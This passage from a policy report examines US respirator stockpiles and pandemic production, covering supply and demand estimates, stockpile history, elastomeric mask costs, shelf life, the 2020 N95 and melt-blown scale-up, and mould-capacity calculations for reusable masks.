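| Needed by all critical workers | 33 million | 16–65 million |
| Quickly available from all sources | 7.1 million | 4.2–12 million |
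| In national, military and hospital stockpiles | 1.5 million | 0.86–2.7 million |
| In national stockpiles alone | 440,000 | 210,000–670,000 |
| Needed to keep respirator production going | 270,000 | 110,000–660,000 |

Even the top of the supply range falls short of the bottom of the demand range. Most of the 7.1 million aren't in stockpiles. About 4.8 million are elastomerics that private employers own for dusty or dirty work, so somebody would have to find, collect and send them to power stations and food plants. Many presumably have exhalation valves, since RAND knows of no major valveless model from before 2020. Those would need a filter fitted over the valve.

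Parts of the supply estimate rest on little data. The hospital figure relies on a 2015 survey of 289 managers, 6% of whom reported stockpiling elastomeric respirators. The federal stockpile figure starts from the number left over from a single purchase and allows for anything from half to double that number. But even if total supply were twice the estimate, more than half of the central estimate of demand would be unmet.

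The last row of the table shows that about 270,000 respirators would protect the people who make respirators and the postal, telecoms and energy workers they depend on. National stockpiles could probably supply that many, so production could continue, provided the government served these workers first. RAND also recommends giving them priority.

The gap between 33 million and 7.1 million respirators is about 26 million. Closing it by day 60 of RAND's outbreak would require making about 430,000 respirators a day, starting on the first day, before anyone had noticed the disease. ALLFED's assumptions about sales and prices imply that Americans normally buy about 9,000 elastomeric respirators a day, so production would have to be nearly fifty times that. *Developing a methodology to collect empirical data that informs policy and practices* (Greenawald, Moore and colleagues, 2021) estimates that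 manufacturers need about three months or more to raise output. By then, half of the critical workers in RAND's outbreak would already be infected. Faster engineering during the outbreak would have to shorten this delay drastically, whereas a stockpile would make the delay much less important.

### How the US stockpile ran down

The Strategic National Stockpile is a network of warehouses at undisclosed locations. After the attacks of September 2001, the government expanded it to prepare for chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, and in 2006 Congress added money to prepare for an influenza pandemic, according to Fortune (2020). During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the stockpile supplied more than 85.1 million disposable respirators, the National Academies report.

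The government never replaced most of them. Susan Gorman, the stockpile's head of science, explained in the National Academies' *PPE/PPT Supply Chain and Standards During COVID-19* (2023) that the stockpile had bought protective equipment in bulk only with emergency money, during the 2009 pandemic, the Ebola outbreak of 2014 and 2015, and COVID-19. GAO, which audits spending for Congress, found that the government committed nearly $5 billion of non-COVID money to medical supplies for the stockpile between 2015 and 2021, mostly for anthrax and smallpox. This made some sense because the stockpile's traditional job was to hold products that nobody else would buy, such as smallpox vaccine. Factories and hospitals do buy respirators, though not enough for a pandemic.

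When COVID-19 arrived, the stockpile had about 13 million N95s. In early March 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which runs the stockpile, said it held about 1% of the respirators that health workers would need in a full-blown pandemic. The existing stock dated from 2009 and had expired. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which approves respirators, happened to be finishing a three-year study of old ones, and the results were good enough for the stockpile to release them. Gorman said that without those results, the stockpile would have had nothing to send. HHS placed its first bulk order for N95s on 12 March, and Fortune reported that large deliveries would not arrive until the end of April.

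The US government then used emergency money to rebuild the reserve quickly. HHS's *Building a More Resilient Strategic National Stockpile* set a goal of stocking 90 days' worth of the most critical supplies, and described $8.8 billion of spending on protective equipment, ventilators and medicines. The stockpile held 142 million N95s in late November 2020, according to Wyoming Public Media (2020), and about 540 million by 2022, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*. In 2022 the government also offered the public about 250 million N95s from the stockpile through pharmacies and health centres.

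If each worker used one disposable respirator a day, even 540 million would last 50 million essential workers only about 10 days, or RAND's 16 million about 34 days.

### What is there in 2026?

The stockpile has bought few reusable respirators by comparison. In 2021 it acquired 375,000 elastomeric half masks and distributed 96,000 of them to try out a national programme, which left about 279,000. In April 2024 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security brought together hospitals, manufacturers and officials to discuss the shortage. The meeting's report, *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection* (Walker, Straus and colleagues, 2024), recommends a first purchase of just 200,000 and notes that the emergency money for protective equipment has run out. In a notice that May (*RFI*, 2024), the federal government asked possible suppliers of elastomeric half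 masks for information, which is a step before buying any. A year later, *Reusable Respirators to Protect Workers at Risk During Emergencies* (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025) still described the great majority of the stockpile's respirators as foreign-made disposables.

The government tends not to disclose what the stockpile contains, and Patel and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether it still holds any elastomerics. N95s typically have a shelf life of five years, so much of the stock bought in 2020 and 2021 has expired or is about to in 2025 and 2026, unless the government has replaced it. Those N95s aren't yet nearly as old as the 2009 respirators were in 2020. The Federation of American Scientists adds that many states have begun to discard their own reserves, as the goods expire and storage starts to look like a waste of money.

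Mulhall and colleagues expect most other countries to face the same shortage, because China and the United States make most of the world's respirators, and even disposable ones ran short worldwide during COVID-19.

Private donors are trying to fill part of the gap. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker behind the four-pillars plan, funds ProEquip, a project that aims to stockpile enough equipment for all essential workers in the United States and develop a way to distribute it. That goal has not yet been reached. Coefficient Giving would also like similar stockpiles in other countries, particularly those with enough industry to make and export medical supplies.

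### What a stockpile would cost

For elastomerics, the price matters as much as the number of workers. Patel and colleagues use $25 each for bulk orders spread over several years, and double that for a one-year rush in which factories have to expand. The Federation of American Scientists gives a typical price of $20 to $40, and the Johns Hopkins recommendation of 200,000 for about $10 million works out at $50. Multiplying out the prices gives:

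| Number of respirators | At $17 each | At $25 each | At $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million (RAND) | $270 million | $400 million | $800 million |
| 30 million | $510 million | $750 million | $1.5 billion |
| 40 million | $680 million | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| 58 million | $990 million | $1.45 billion | $2.9 billion |

The last row is an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which Walker and colleagues cite. It covers the whole essential workforce for 150 days and allows for loss and damage.

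A budget of $500 million for 30 million respirators would require a price below $17 each, and none of these sources supports a price that low. A reasonable planning figure is about $25 each if they are bought over several years and $50 if they are bought within one, so 40 million would cost about $1 billion or $2 billion, respectively. A very large order might get a better price, depending on what a respirator costs to make. RAND's 10 million air cleaners would add $500 million to $1 billion, and none of these figures includes storage.

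Disposable respirators would cost more than reusable elastomeric ones. Giving 16 million workers one N95 a day for 130 days would take about 2.1 billion N95s, which would cost more than $2 billion at roughly $1 each. RAND's elastomeric respirators, at $25 each, would cost a fifth as much, take up about 1.5% of the warehouse space, and leak less, though they would need some spare filters.

### Keeping a stockpile usable

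A product's shelf life is how long its manufacturer vouches for it in storage. For elastomerics, RAND gives 5 to 10 years for the facepiece and 2 to 5 for the filters, while Snyder-Beattie's figure was 20 years. Part of the difference may be that the rubber lasts longer than manufacturers promise, but a government buyer generally has to go by the label. Moore, Greenawald and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tips for Managing Personal Protective Equipment in Your Stockpile* that a respirator past its shelf life no longer counts as NIOSH-approved. Filters and batteries also age at different rates from the rest of the respirator, so a stockpile manager has to track and replace them separately.

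Storage conditions affect how well old stock works. Manufacturers generally want N95s kept between −20 and 35°C and below 80% humidity. When Greenawald and colleagues visited ten US stockpiles between 2017 and 2019, four neither controlled nor monitored temperature or humidity. Some had stacked pallets so that the bottom one carried the weight of more than four others, and at one site a pallet had fallen over. Of the roughly 53 million respirators held in 20 stockpiles, 69% had been in storage for 5 to 10 years.

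Old respirators often still work. NIOSH's data suggested that the expired ones sent out in 2020 protected people as well as before. However, AIHA's *NIOSH Tests Effects of Stockpiling Respirators on Fit, Strap Elasticity* (2021) reports that NIOSH's tests also found substantial differences between some stockpiled models and respirators bought on the open market. Stockpile managers have to test samples because they can't assume that every box has aged equally well.

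Hospitals or distributors can avoid some of this waste through rotation, using the oldest respirators in everyday work and replacing them with new ones. This suits N95s, which hospitals use all the time, but few hospitals use elastomerics. One participant at the Johns Hopkins meeting warned that without routine use, elastomerics would all have to be kept in a central stockpile until they expired. If hospitals adopted them for everyday work, rotation would be possible, and staff would already know which model fits them.

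Walker and colleagues also want the government to spread its purchases over the product's shelf life. For 40 million facepieces that last ten years, that means buying 4 million a year, which would cost $100 million a year at $25 each. On ALLFED's assumptions, this would more than double normal US sales, and it would give manufacturers a reason to keep extra machines and trained staff. However, the stockpile would take ten years to fill. Buying everything at once would protect people sooner, but manufacturers might then get few orders for years, and all the facepieces would expire together.

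## What happened when factories tried to scale up in 2020?

In 2020, US factories raised their output of N95s at least fivefold, but this took about a year. They had experienced engineers, eager buyers and nearly $300 million in federal subsidies, so their record is probably the best evidence on how quickly people can expand production in an emergency. They spent much of that year waiting for machines and filter material, and newcomers also waited for tests and approval, but very few got stuck because they couldn't design a respirator.

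### Output in the United States and China

Before the pandemic, US companies made about 30 million N95s a month, according to *COVID-19 Related Goods*, a December 2020 study by the US International Trade Commission. Most went to mines, building sites and other industrial workplaces. *One Year Later* (Stubblefield, 2021) gives a figure of 20 million. The largest producer, 3M, could make 22 million a month.

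| | All US makers, per month | 3M's US plants, per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20–30 million | 22 million |
| Late March 2020 | | 35 million |
| Early April 2020 | 50 million | |
| June 2020 | | 50 million |
| September 2020 | at least 110 million | |
| December 2020 | 150 million | 95 million |

The March figure comes from 3M (2020) and the April figure from Bangkok Post's *3M CEO on N95 masks*. The other figures come from USITC and Stubblefield.

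The first increase came quickly because 3M and some competitors keep spare capacity for emergencies. 3M ran its plants around the clock, hired workers and warned its suppliers. Even so, Nicole McCullough of 3M told a National Academies workshop, reaching full capacity took time, because neither the company nor its suppliers kept large inventories. Going much further required new machines. 3M expected to start a new line in South Dakota only in October, according to MassDevice's *Why is there still an N95 shortage?*

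Growing from 30 million to 150 million in twelve months means doubling about every five months, whereas infections in RAND's worst-case outbreak double every three and a half days.

China increased production faster. On 6 March, six weeks after the lockdown of Wuhan, its government announced that daily N95 output had risen from 200,000 early in the epidemic to 1.6 million (Bown, 2021, *How COVID-19 Medical Supply Shortages Led to Extraordinary Trade and Industrial Policy*). That is about 48 million a month, roughly what all US factories were making in April. Part of the rise was probably due to factories reopening, since many had closed for the Lunar New Year and stayed shut. The government had also taken control of mask production and distribution in early February (Cecire, 2020, *COVID-19 and Domestic PPE Production and Distribution*). By April, China was exporting nearly twice as many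 masks and respirators as before the pandemic, at about eight times the price.

### When did supply catch up?

In March 2020, HHS estimated that US health workers would need 300 million N95s a month in a pandemic. US factories didn't reach half of that until the end of the year. Imports, nearly all from China, more than made up the difference. In September 2020, the US imported 555 million N95s and made at least 110 million, for a total of more than twice the HHS estimate.

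Yet in November, USITC still found that demand far exceeded supply. Many of the imports presumably went to other workplaces and the public, and hospitals distrusted many of the rest. They had some reason to: when NIOSH tested respirators that had entered under an emergency authorisation, 40% failed the US filtration standard.

The shortage eased over the winter. Monthly imports fell from 620 million in July 2020 to 76 million in March 2021, and the average import price fell from $1.85 to $0.36. In April 2021, CDC advised hospitals to stop decontaminating disposable respirators for reuse. So supply caught up about a year after the shortage began, partly because use had fallen. In a survey of 20,000 nurses in the summer of 2020, 68% said they had to reuse N95s, and Stubblefield reports that hospitals bought fewer once reuse became normal.

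### How melt-blown media is made

N95s ran short partly because their filter layer is hard to make. The process has four steps:

1. A machine melts beads of polypropylene, a cheap and common plastic, and forces the liquid through a die, a metal block with a row of very fine holes.
2. Jets of hot air catch the strands as they leave the die and stretch them into fibres less than 5 micrometres thick.
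3. The fibres land in a tangle on a moving surface and stick together as a web. For N95s, the web weighs about 33 to 41 grams per square metre.
4. The web passes through a corona discharge, a high-voltage discharge into the air, which leaves a lasting electric charge in the plastic.

The charge pulls particles onto the fibres, so the fabric can catch them even though the gaps between the fibres are often much larger than the particles. Air passes easily through these gaps, which lets the wearer breathe. Melt-blown fabric tears easily, so mask makers put it between two layers of spunbond, a stronger fabric.

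Small differences in the plastic matter a great deal. Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee made fabric from several commercial grades of polypropylene and found that its ability to hold a charge depended mainly on how the plastic crystallised. Wang, Roschli and colleagues (2021) report in *Recent developments in filtration media and respirator technology in response to COVID-19* that the laboratory then gave its process settings and charging method to Cummins Filtration. Cummins went on to supply fabric to the mask maker DemeTECH, whose N95 won NIOSH approval. So a newcomer could learn the process if someone who had worked it out was willing to share it.

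In 2019 the United States had 85 melt-blown production lines that could make 198,000 tonnes a year, mostly for absorbent pads, insulation and other filters. Only about 860 tonnes went into N95s, or about 2.4 grams each for 360 million respirators a year. At that rate, the 300 million a month that HHS wanted would have needed about 8,600 tonnes a year, or 4% of existing capacity. But many of the other lines would have needed new parts or alterations before they could make N95 material.

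Nonwovens Industry's *Reicofil Shortens Meltblown Line Supply to 3.5 Months* (2020) describes a German production line that would make 550 tonnes of melt-blown fabric a year. Only about 16 such lines would have covered the whole HHS estimate, but surgical masks also use melt-blown fabric, and other countries wanted the same machines.

### Waiting for machines

Reicofil, a subsidiary of the German company Reifenhäuser, is the leading maker of melt-blown lines. It sold two in 2019. In early 2020 it started building three more before it had any orders, and it later delivered up to one a week, Nonwovens Industry reported in March 2021. It managed this by offering only two standard widths and renting space, workers and machinery from a nearby company that had lost business.

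This was roughly a 25-fold increase and probably the most impressive engineering feat of the surge, but customers still waited longer. Delivery normally took nine months. In March 2020 Reicofil promised delivery in three and a half, but it received 40 orders between February and July, and by mid-2020 a new customer faced a wait of 14 to 16 months, according to Nonwovens News' *Reicofil in a sold out situation*.

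Chinese machine builders delivered more than 100 cheaper lines over the same months. The sales director of Reicofil, a competitor, said buyers of the Chinese lines couldn't reach N95 quality and were "desperately asking for help". USITC also found that much of China's new melt-blown fabric fell short of the N95 standard. Some existing equipment proved more useful. Reifenhäuser used its own pilot line to make enough fabric for a million masks a day, DW reported. The fabric company Berry Global converted a pilot line in Virginia to commercial production.

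The machines that cut and assemble N95s were much cheaper, at $125,000 to $300,000 each. One makes 25 to 50 respirators a minute, or 1.1 to 2.2 million a month if it runs continuously. To make 300 million a month, the country would have needed 140 to 280 machines, for less than $90 million. But most came from Asia, and by March 2020 the manufacturers were quoting delays of three to six months. Training the operators took another 10 to 15 days. A machine shop in Kentucky began building the machines too. By the summer, companies around the world had installed large numbers of mask machines but had no melt-blown fabric to put in them.

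Even the elastic for straps became a problem. Fulflex, based in Vermont, said it was the only US company specialising in rubber straps for N95s and masks. In September 2020 it was running at full capacity and considering a new plant, which would take 9 to 12 months to start up. If engineers had removed the delay in filter fabric, the supply of straps would soon have held up production.

### What government orders achieved

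The Defense Production Act is a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put government orders first. In April 2020, the Trump administration used it to have 3M import 166.5 million respirators from its plants in Asia over three months. 3M reported in July that it had done so. The imports averaged about 55 million a month, slightly more than all US factories were making when the order began. Bown cautions that 3M might have imported many of them anyway, and other countries presumably got fewer as a result.

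The administration also asked 3M to stop exporting US-made respirators to Canada and Latin America, though it exempted Canada and Mexico within weeks. On 2 March, in an earlier change that cost almost nothing, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had allowed hospitals to use N95s that NIOSH had approved only for industry. This gave hospitals access to a much larger supply than usual, because more than 95% of US N95 use had been industrial.

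Money for new capacity came later. The Department of Defense announced its first N95 subsidies on 11 April, giving $132 million to 3M, Honeywell and O&M Halyard. That was 79 days after the lockdown of Wuhan, and in RAND's scenario an outbreak infects half of all critical workers in the same time. 3M received another $126 million in May and $37 million in November, and smaller grants went to makers of melt-blown fabric. One of these grants looks like very good value, at $2.75 million for a line that could supply fabric for up to 720 million N95s a year.

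Bown concludes that subsidies for protective equipment other than N95s could hardly have affected supply before late 2020. Cecire writes that the government applied the Defense Production Act selectively and unevenly, perhaps because few officials had used it in a national emergency. Deciding to pay for melt-blown lines earlier, in January or February, might have saved more time than anything a factory could have done in the summer.

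### Newcomers and improvised equipment

Powered respirators were also scarce, and outsiders did try to design new ones. Ford worked with 3M on an emergency model that weighed 2.7 kilograms, ran for four to six hours and sold for about $715, compared with about $800 for a cheap commercial model.

The best-documented attempt came from the Greater Boston Pandemic Fabrication Team, or PanFab, a volunteer group of engineers, scientists and clinicians that included three graduate students working full time. *De Novo Powered Air-Purifying Respirator Design and Fabrication for Pandemic Response* (Kothakonda, Atta and colleagues, 2021) describes two versions of the team's respirator. One had a custom housing and filters. The other used vacuum-cleaner filters from a hardware shop and a waterproof pistol case to hold the fan and battery. The team estimated that a manufacturer could produce the custom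 version for $310.

Commercial test laboratories had long queues, so PanFab improvised its tests as well. Both kinds of filter stopped at least 99.99% of salt particles 0.3 micrometres across, above the required 99.97%. The custom filter also passed a test with oil droplets, but the vacuum-cleaner filters caught only 99.2 to 99.6% of them. The team thought this was acceptable for hospitals, where there is little oil in the air. The fan delivered about 240 litres a minute, above the minimum of 170. The team checked for leaks by spraying a bitter chemical around one volunteer, who tasted nothing.

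Four people then tried the respirators and rated them in a questionnaire. Two were clinicians who hadn't regularly used powered respirators before the pandemic, and two were research technicians who had. On a scale of 1 to 5, the custom version averaged 4 for how it compared with their existing equipment and 5 for comfort, while the pistol-case version averaged 3 and 3.25. The design was promising, but with one person in the leak test, four assessors and no trial in a working hospital, there was little evidence on whether it would fit most faces or survive months of use.

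The project took eight months. The team had a specification and a prototype after three months, and spent two more adapting the parts for mass production by injection moulding. Working out how to test the respirator took five months, partly in parallel with this work. Kothakonda and colleagues call testing, rather than design or fabrication, the primary challenge. NIOSH's procedures specified particular equipment but didn't always explain the purpose of each test, so the team struggled to find valid substitutes. NIOSH also certifies only products from manufacturers with an approved quality system, and a group of volunteers could not qualify as one. All the team's applications for competitive funding failed because reviewers didn't consider respirator research innovative.

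Designs for 3D printing were even easier to get. *Not Enough PPE?* (Diamond, 2022) describes a March 2020 agreement between the FDA, the Veterans Health Administration (which runs hospitals for former soldiers) and the manufacturing institute America Makes. They collected designs for protective equipment and medical accessories on a National Institutes of Health website, and within a month people had uploaded 488. Designs circulating elsewhere online often had little documentation and no test results, so the Veterans Health Administration itself printed and tested many of those on the site. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which also worked on pandemic equipment, similarly reported that for some inventions "the design is done but the data are lacking."

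### Why hospitals hesitated

Hospitals worried about the quality of improvised equipment and about who would be liable if it failed. They had more reason to worry about respirators than about face shields, which anyone can inspect. A nurse can't tell by looking whether a respirator filters properly, and a weak seal or uncharged filter could expose the wearer without warning.

Buyers were also hesitant about factory-made products. The FDA authorised certain Chinese respirators in April 2020, then withdrew authorisation for those from more than 60 manufacturers in May. Counterfeits were common, and some buyers lost large sums to fraudulent sellers. Staff preferred the cup-shaped N95s they knew. This distrust hurt new US companies, even those with NIOSH-approved products, because hospitals bought through long-term contracts and did not expect the new companies to last.

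### The new producers after 2021

Up to 20 new US companies had received NIOSH approval by the end of 2020, just as sales began to fall. Hospitals were slow to buy from them and industrial demand hadn't grown. Facebook, Instagram and Google had banned N95 advertisements in March 2020 to deter profiteers, so the companies couldn't easily sell to the public. Export restrictions lasted until the end of June 2021, while other countries were still short of respirators.

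In May 2021 an association of 26 small mask makers wrote to President Biden that Chinese companies were selling masks in the United States below cost. It warned that 54% of its members' production would stop within 60 days and about 85% within a year. The association was asking for protection from imports, so it had reason to exaggerate, but later events seem to support its warning. Anne Miller, who ran Project N95, a non-profit that helped people find genuine equipment, said at a workshop in March 2023 that most of the domestic manufacturers that started during the pandemic had closed or were about to (National Academies, *Marketing, Stockpiling, and Distribution*, 2023).

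Prestige Ameritech, a Texas mask maker, had already expanded without guaranteed orders during the 2009 influenza pandemic and got into financial trouble when demand collapsed. Companies that went through 2009 or 2021 have good reason to wait for a contract before buying machines, which adds to the delay in the next pandemic.

### How often was design the problem?

The table groups the main efforts of 2020 by what delayed them most. "Tooling" includes production machinery, and "approval" includes the required testing. Some of these classifications are debatable.

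| Effort | Main delay | Other delays |
|---|---|---|
| Established N95 makers | Tooling | Materials |
| New US makers of N95s | Tooling, then trust | Materials, approval, finance |
| Buyers of Reicofil's melt-blown lines | Tooling | Finance |
| Buyers of cheap Chinese melt-blown lines | Design of the process | |
| Fulflex's strap factory | Finance | Tooling |
| PanFab's powered respirator | Approval | Finance, design |
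| 3D-printed designs | Trust | Approval |

A lack of design skill was the main cause of delay in one of the seven cases, where the buyers were missing knowledge of how to run a process rather than a product drawing. It was a smaller problem elsewhere. PanFab lost time looking for basic design requirements, and some new N95 makers had to find their own way of reaching the required filtration because of patents.

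The count probably understates design problems, because teams that never built a working prototype would have left little record. It also understates the value of engineering more broadly. Tooling was the most common delay, and Reicofil shortened it through engineering and planning. It cut the number of variants, started early and used borrowed workshops. More people able to build and tune melt-blown lines would have helped a great deal in February 2020, but far less by October.

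The large manufacturers mostly made more of the same disposable respirators instead of redesigning them to get around the shortage of filter fabric. Reusable respirators have filters that last for months, so the same supply of fabric could protect many more people if factories could make enough facepieces.

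## What limits the production of reusable respirators?

The facepiece is the part of a reusable respirator most likely to run short, because silicone is slow to mould and toolmakers need weeks to build each mould. Factories can make filters much faster, as long as they can get the filter fabric. To produce 40 million half masks in 90 days, manufacturers would need about 100 facepiece moulds running day and night, or nearly 200 if they had to build the moulds first.

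### The parts of a half mask

| Part | Usual material | How factories make it | What could hold it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facepiece | Silicone or another rubber | Injection into a hot mould, often followed by time in an oven | Moulds, and presses that can handle liquid silicone |
| Valves | Thin rubber flaps on plastic seats | Moulding, then a leak check | Precision, since a flap that sits badly leaks |
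| Straps | Elastic with plastic buckles | Weaving or extruding, then clipping together | The few specialist elastic makers |
| Filter housing | Polypropylene | Fast injection moulding, then welding | Little, once the moulds exist |
| Filter media | Usually charged melt-blown fibre | Melt-blowing and charging | Competition from makers of disposable masks |

To make the facepiece, a press injects liquid silicone, kept at 20 to 25°C, into a mould at 160 to 220°C, where it quickly sets into rubber. The two halves of the mould have to meet very precisely because liquid silicone is runny enough to escape through tiny gaps, according to PlasticPortal.eu's *LSR processing from a single source*.

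Facepieces are also hard to mould because a good one is thick where it holds the filters and as thin as a membrane where it touches the skin. Smart Molding's *Face mask production*, which describes the work of the mould maker Rico, explains that engineers struggle to predict how silicone will flow through such a shape. They can simulate the part and its removal from the mould, but still rely on experience to get the last details right. Masks needed in a hurry are rarely silicone, according to the article.

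Greenawald, Haas and D'Alessandro note in *Elastomeric Half Mask Respirators* that particle filters from one manufacturer don't fit another's facepieces. If one company runs out of filters, its customers can't use a competitor's. Military-style gas masks avoid this problem because emergency workers can swap approved canisters between brands.

### How many moulds would 40 million take?

A mould's daily output depends on how many cavities it has, how long each cycle takes and how much of the day it runs:

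output per day = cavities × 86,400 × running fraction / cycle time in seconds

Suppose, as an illustration, that a mould has eight cavities and a 60-second cycle, and runs 90% of the time. It would make about 10,400 facepieces a day. Making 40 million in 90 days, or about 444,000 a day, would take 43 such moulds.

In 2020, Arburg, a German company that builds moulding machines, made a silicone mask for its own staff and for hospitals. Plastech's *Arburg manufactures high-tech masks* (2020) reports that a four-cavity mould was expected to produce at least 15,000 masks a week in two shifts, or twice as many around the clock. The round-the-clock rate is about 4,300 masks a day, or one cycle of four masks every 80 seconds.

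| | Illustrative mould | Arburg's mould |
|---|---|---|
| Cavities | 8 | 4 |
| Facepieces per day | 10,400 | 4,300 |
| Moulds needed for 40 million in 90 days | 43 | 104 |
| Moulds needed if the first 41 days go on development | 79 | about 190 |

The last row uses the 41 days Arburg took to get from the start of the project to series production, as reported in MoldMaking Technology's *Arburg Filter Production Rounds Off Facemask Project*. Building the moulds took about five weeks, which Arburg called a record. At that pace, a 90-day target would leave only 49 days for production.

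Most manufacturers would probably be slower than Arburg, which already owned the presses, had specialist partners for nearly every step, and received donated silicone. The first version of its mask also had no filter, only a cover that directed the wearer's breath downwards, so it was an easier product than an approved respirator. A company copying an existing respirator would save some design time, but its toolmakers would still have to cut the steel for the moulds. AI systems might shorten the drawing and simulation more than the cutting.

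Buying the moulds beforehand would remove much of this delay. At an assumed $150,000 each, 104 moulds would cost about $16 million, compared with about $1 billion for a finished stockpile of 40 million respirators. The buyer would also have to reserve presses and silicone, and test the moulds occasionally. Even so, respirators would arrive gradually over 90 days, too late for many workers in a fast outbreak.

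Filter housings need far fewer machines. Arburg's four-cavity mould made about 2,500 housings an hour, with a cycle of 5.5 seconds. A partner then welded filter fabric into them. At that speed, 17 moulds running 90% of the time could make 80 million housings in 90 days, enough for two on each of 40 million masks. A cartridge with a separate front and back would need twice as many moulds.

The amount of fabric needed is harder to estimate because filter designs differ. If a pair of reusable filters contains one to ten times the 2.4 grams of melt-blown fabric in an N95, 40 million pairs need 96 to 960 tonnes. One to seven production lines of the German type described earlier could make that in 90 days. The same 960 tonnes would make 400 million N95s, enough for 40 million workers to use one a day for ten days. So there should be enough fabric, unless makers of disposable masks have already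 bought it all, as they nearly did in 2020.

Arburg's workers also put the plastic shield and elastic bands on by hand. If each mask takes three minutes to assemble, 444,000 masks a day would require about 2,800 people working eight-hour shifts. A large manufacturer could find and train that many people in the weeks it spends waiting for moulds.

### Protection and price compared

Whether elastomerics are worth this effort depends partly on the filter. *Comparison of Simulated Workplace Protection Factors* (He, Vo and colleagues, 2015) tested eight respirator models on 25 people, who bent, turned their heads and scooped from a bucket in a chamber full of fine salt particles. Half of the models had N95 filters, and the other half had P100 filters, which resist oil and catch at least 99.97% of test particles.

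The filter's grade mattered more than the type of facepiece. With N95 filters, the two disposable respirators averaged protection factors of 110 and 114 against the smallest particles, and the two elastomeric respirators averaged 108 and 358. With P100 filters, the disposables averaged about 4,600 and 9,400, and the elastomerics about 11,000 and 12,600.

Walker and colleagues report that a speaker at the Johns Hopkins meeting said the opposite, attributing the advantage of elastomerics to smaller leaks rather than better filters. Both claims can be true. Everybody in the chamber study had just passed a fit test, so leaks were tiny and the filter limited protection. Among people with badly fitting masks, leaks would matter far more than any difference between filters.

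RAND's plan assumes an inward protection factor of 200. In the chamber, every test of elastomeric respirators with P100 filters exceeded that. With N95 filters, 26% of tests of one elastomeric and 86% of tests of the other fell short. A buyer who chooses N95 filters to save money could therefore miss the plan's target even with a perfect facepiece. He and colleagues warn that protection at work would probably be lower than in the laboratory.

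Hard physical work increases the difference in protection between elastomeric respirators and N95s. In *Effectiveness of Elastomeric Half-Mask Respirators vs N95 Filtering Facepiece Respirators*, Barros, Sifri and colleagues (2021) exposed hospital staff to a bitter spray inside a hood while the staff did chest compressions on a dummy. None of the 36 people in elastomerics tasted the spray, but 18 of the 64 in N95s did. The hospital had not assigned masks at random, and it reused its N95s up to six times, so wear may explain some of the difference.

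Some field measurements of powered respirators fall well below the protection factor of about 10,000 that advocates of stockpiling often claim. *Powered Air Purifying Respirators (PAPRs) for Protection from Respirable Dust* cites a Japanese workplace study in which the factor ranged from 16 to 993 and averaged 117. It also cites aircraft painters for whom the factor exceeded 1,000, so protection evidently depends heavily on the model and the job.

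| Type | Measured protection factor | Price | Price per day over 180 days | Figures from advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Under 10 | $0.05–0.10 | $0.05–0.10 | All |
| Disposable N95 | 110–114 (laboratory) | About $1 | $1 | Price |
| Elastomeric, N95 filters | 108–358 (laboratory) | $20–40 | $0.11–0.22 | Price |
| Elastomeric, P100 filters | 11,000–12,600 (laboratory) | $20–40 | $0.11–0.22 | Price |
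| Powered respirator | 16–993 (workplace) | About $1,400 | $7.80 | None |

The daily figures assume a new disposable mask each day and leave out cleaning, batteries and spare filters. The elastomeric prices come from the Federation of American Scientists, which wants employers to stock reusable respirators. *Aerosol-generating otolaryngology procedures and the need for enhanced PPE*, a medical review with no stake in the question, states only that elastomerics usually cost less than $100. The $1,400 price for a powered respirator comes from the same review.

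How much a hospital saves with reusable respirators depends on the price of N95s and how long each one is used. In an example from the manufacturer MSA Safety's online calculator, a hospital with 250 users saves $156,562.50 in the first year by spending $33.75 per person on an elastomeric and two sets of filters instead of $660 on N95s. The example assumes that each person uses a new $2.75 N95 every working day. If N95s cost $1 and each lasted five days, they would cost $48 per person, and the cost of cleaning elastomerics could easily cancel the savings. Walker and colleagues quote overlapping consultancy estimates of $62.50 to $392.50 per person per year for N95s and $30 to $180 for elastomerics.

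In 2020, a group of 12 hospitals bought 10,000 elastomeric respirators and stopped using N95s altogether, according to *Supplementing the Supply of N95s with Reusable Elastomeric Half Mask Respirators*. The group estimated that after one month, the elastomerics had cost a tenth of what disposables would have.

Some workers can't wear a tight mask, for example because they have a beard. Gryphon Scientific therefore recommended that powered respirators make up 10% of stockpiles. For 40 million workers, that would mean 4 million powered respirators at $1,400 each. They would cost $5.6 billion, about six times as much as $25 elastomeric respirators for the other 36 million workers. Powered respirators are also more complicated to make. Bullard, a US manufacturer, says that a calibration machine limited its production in 2020. Engineers from Toyota helped to automate the calibration and halve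 the time it took, and Bullard made more respirators in April 2020 than in all of 2019.

### Fit without a fitting session

Elastomeric respirators are slightly easier to fit than N95s. Greenawald and colleagues describe a simulated outbreak in which 92.2% of hospital workers with elastomerics passed their first fit test, compared with 88.5% of those with N95s. At the elastomeric pass rate, about 3 million of 40 million workers would fail their first test and need an adjustment, another size or another model.

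Passing a fit test once doesn't guarantee a good fit later. Nearly half of health workers who retake an N95 fit test after three months fail it, according to *Elastomeric respirators are safer and more sustainable alternatives to disposable N95 masks*. In an emergency, many people won't get even one test. In *Examining the Roles of Training, Fit Testing, and Safety Climate*, Edirisooriya and Haas (2023) surveyed 882 health workers and emergency responders whose employers had received elastomerics from the federal stockpile. By the time they answered, 65.9% had taken a fit test and 63.4% had received training. Those with training rated their confidence in the mask's protection against COVID-19 at 80 out of 100, compared with 64 for those without.

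One solution is standard sizing. One company's "medium" may fit differently from another's, so workers who switch brands need a new fit test. The National Academies propose common standards under which the same size would give the same fit across brands. Several factories could then fill one order. Manufacturers would still need separate moulds for each size, and if they misjudged the mix of face sizes, some sizes would run short while others sat unused.

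Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a transparent elastomeric respirator with sensors that check the fit and show when the filters are full. Lab Manager reports that all 40 people who tried it passed a fit test. With so few people, the true failure rate could still be around 7%, about the same as for ordinary elastomerics. Adding sensors would also give up the great advantage of ordinary elastomerics, which is that they have no electronics.

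### Breathing out through the filter

Leaving out the exhalation valve simplifies the facepiece, but the wearer must then exhale through the filters. By late 2021, MSA, GVS, AirBoss and Dentec had won approval for valveless half masks.

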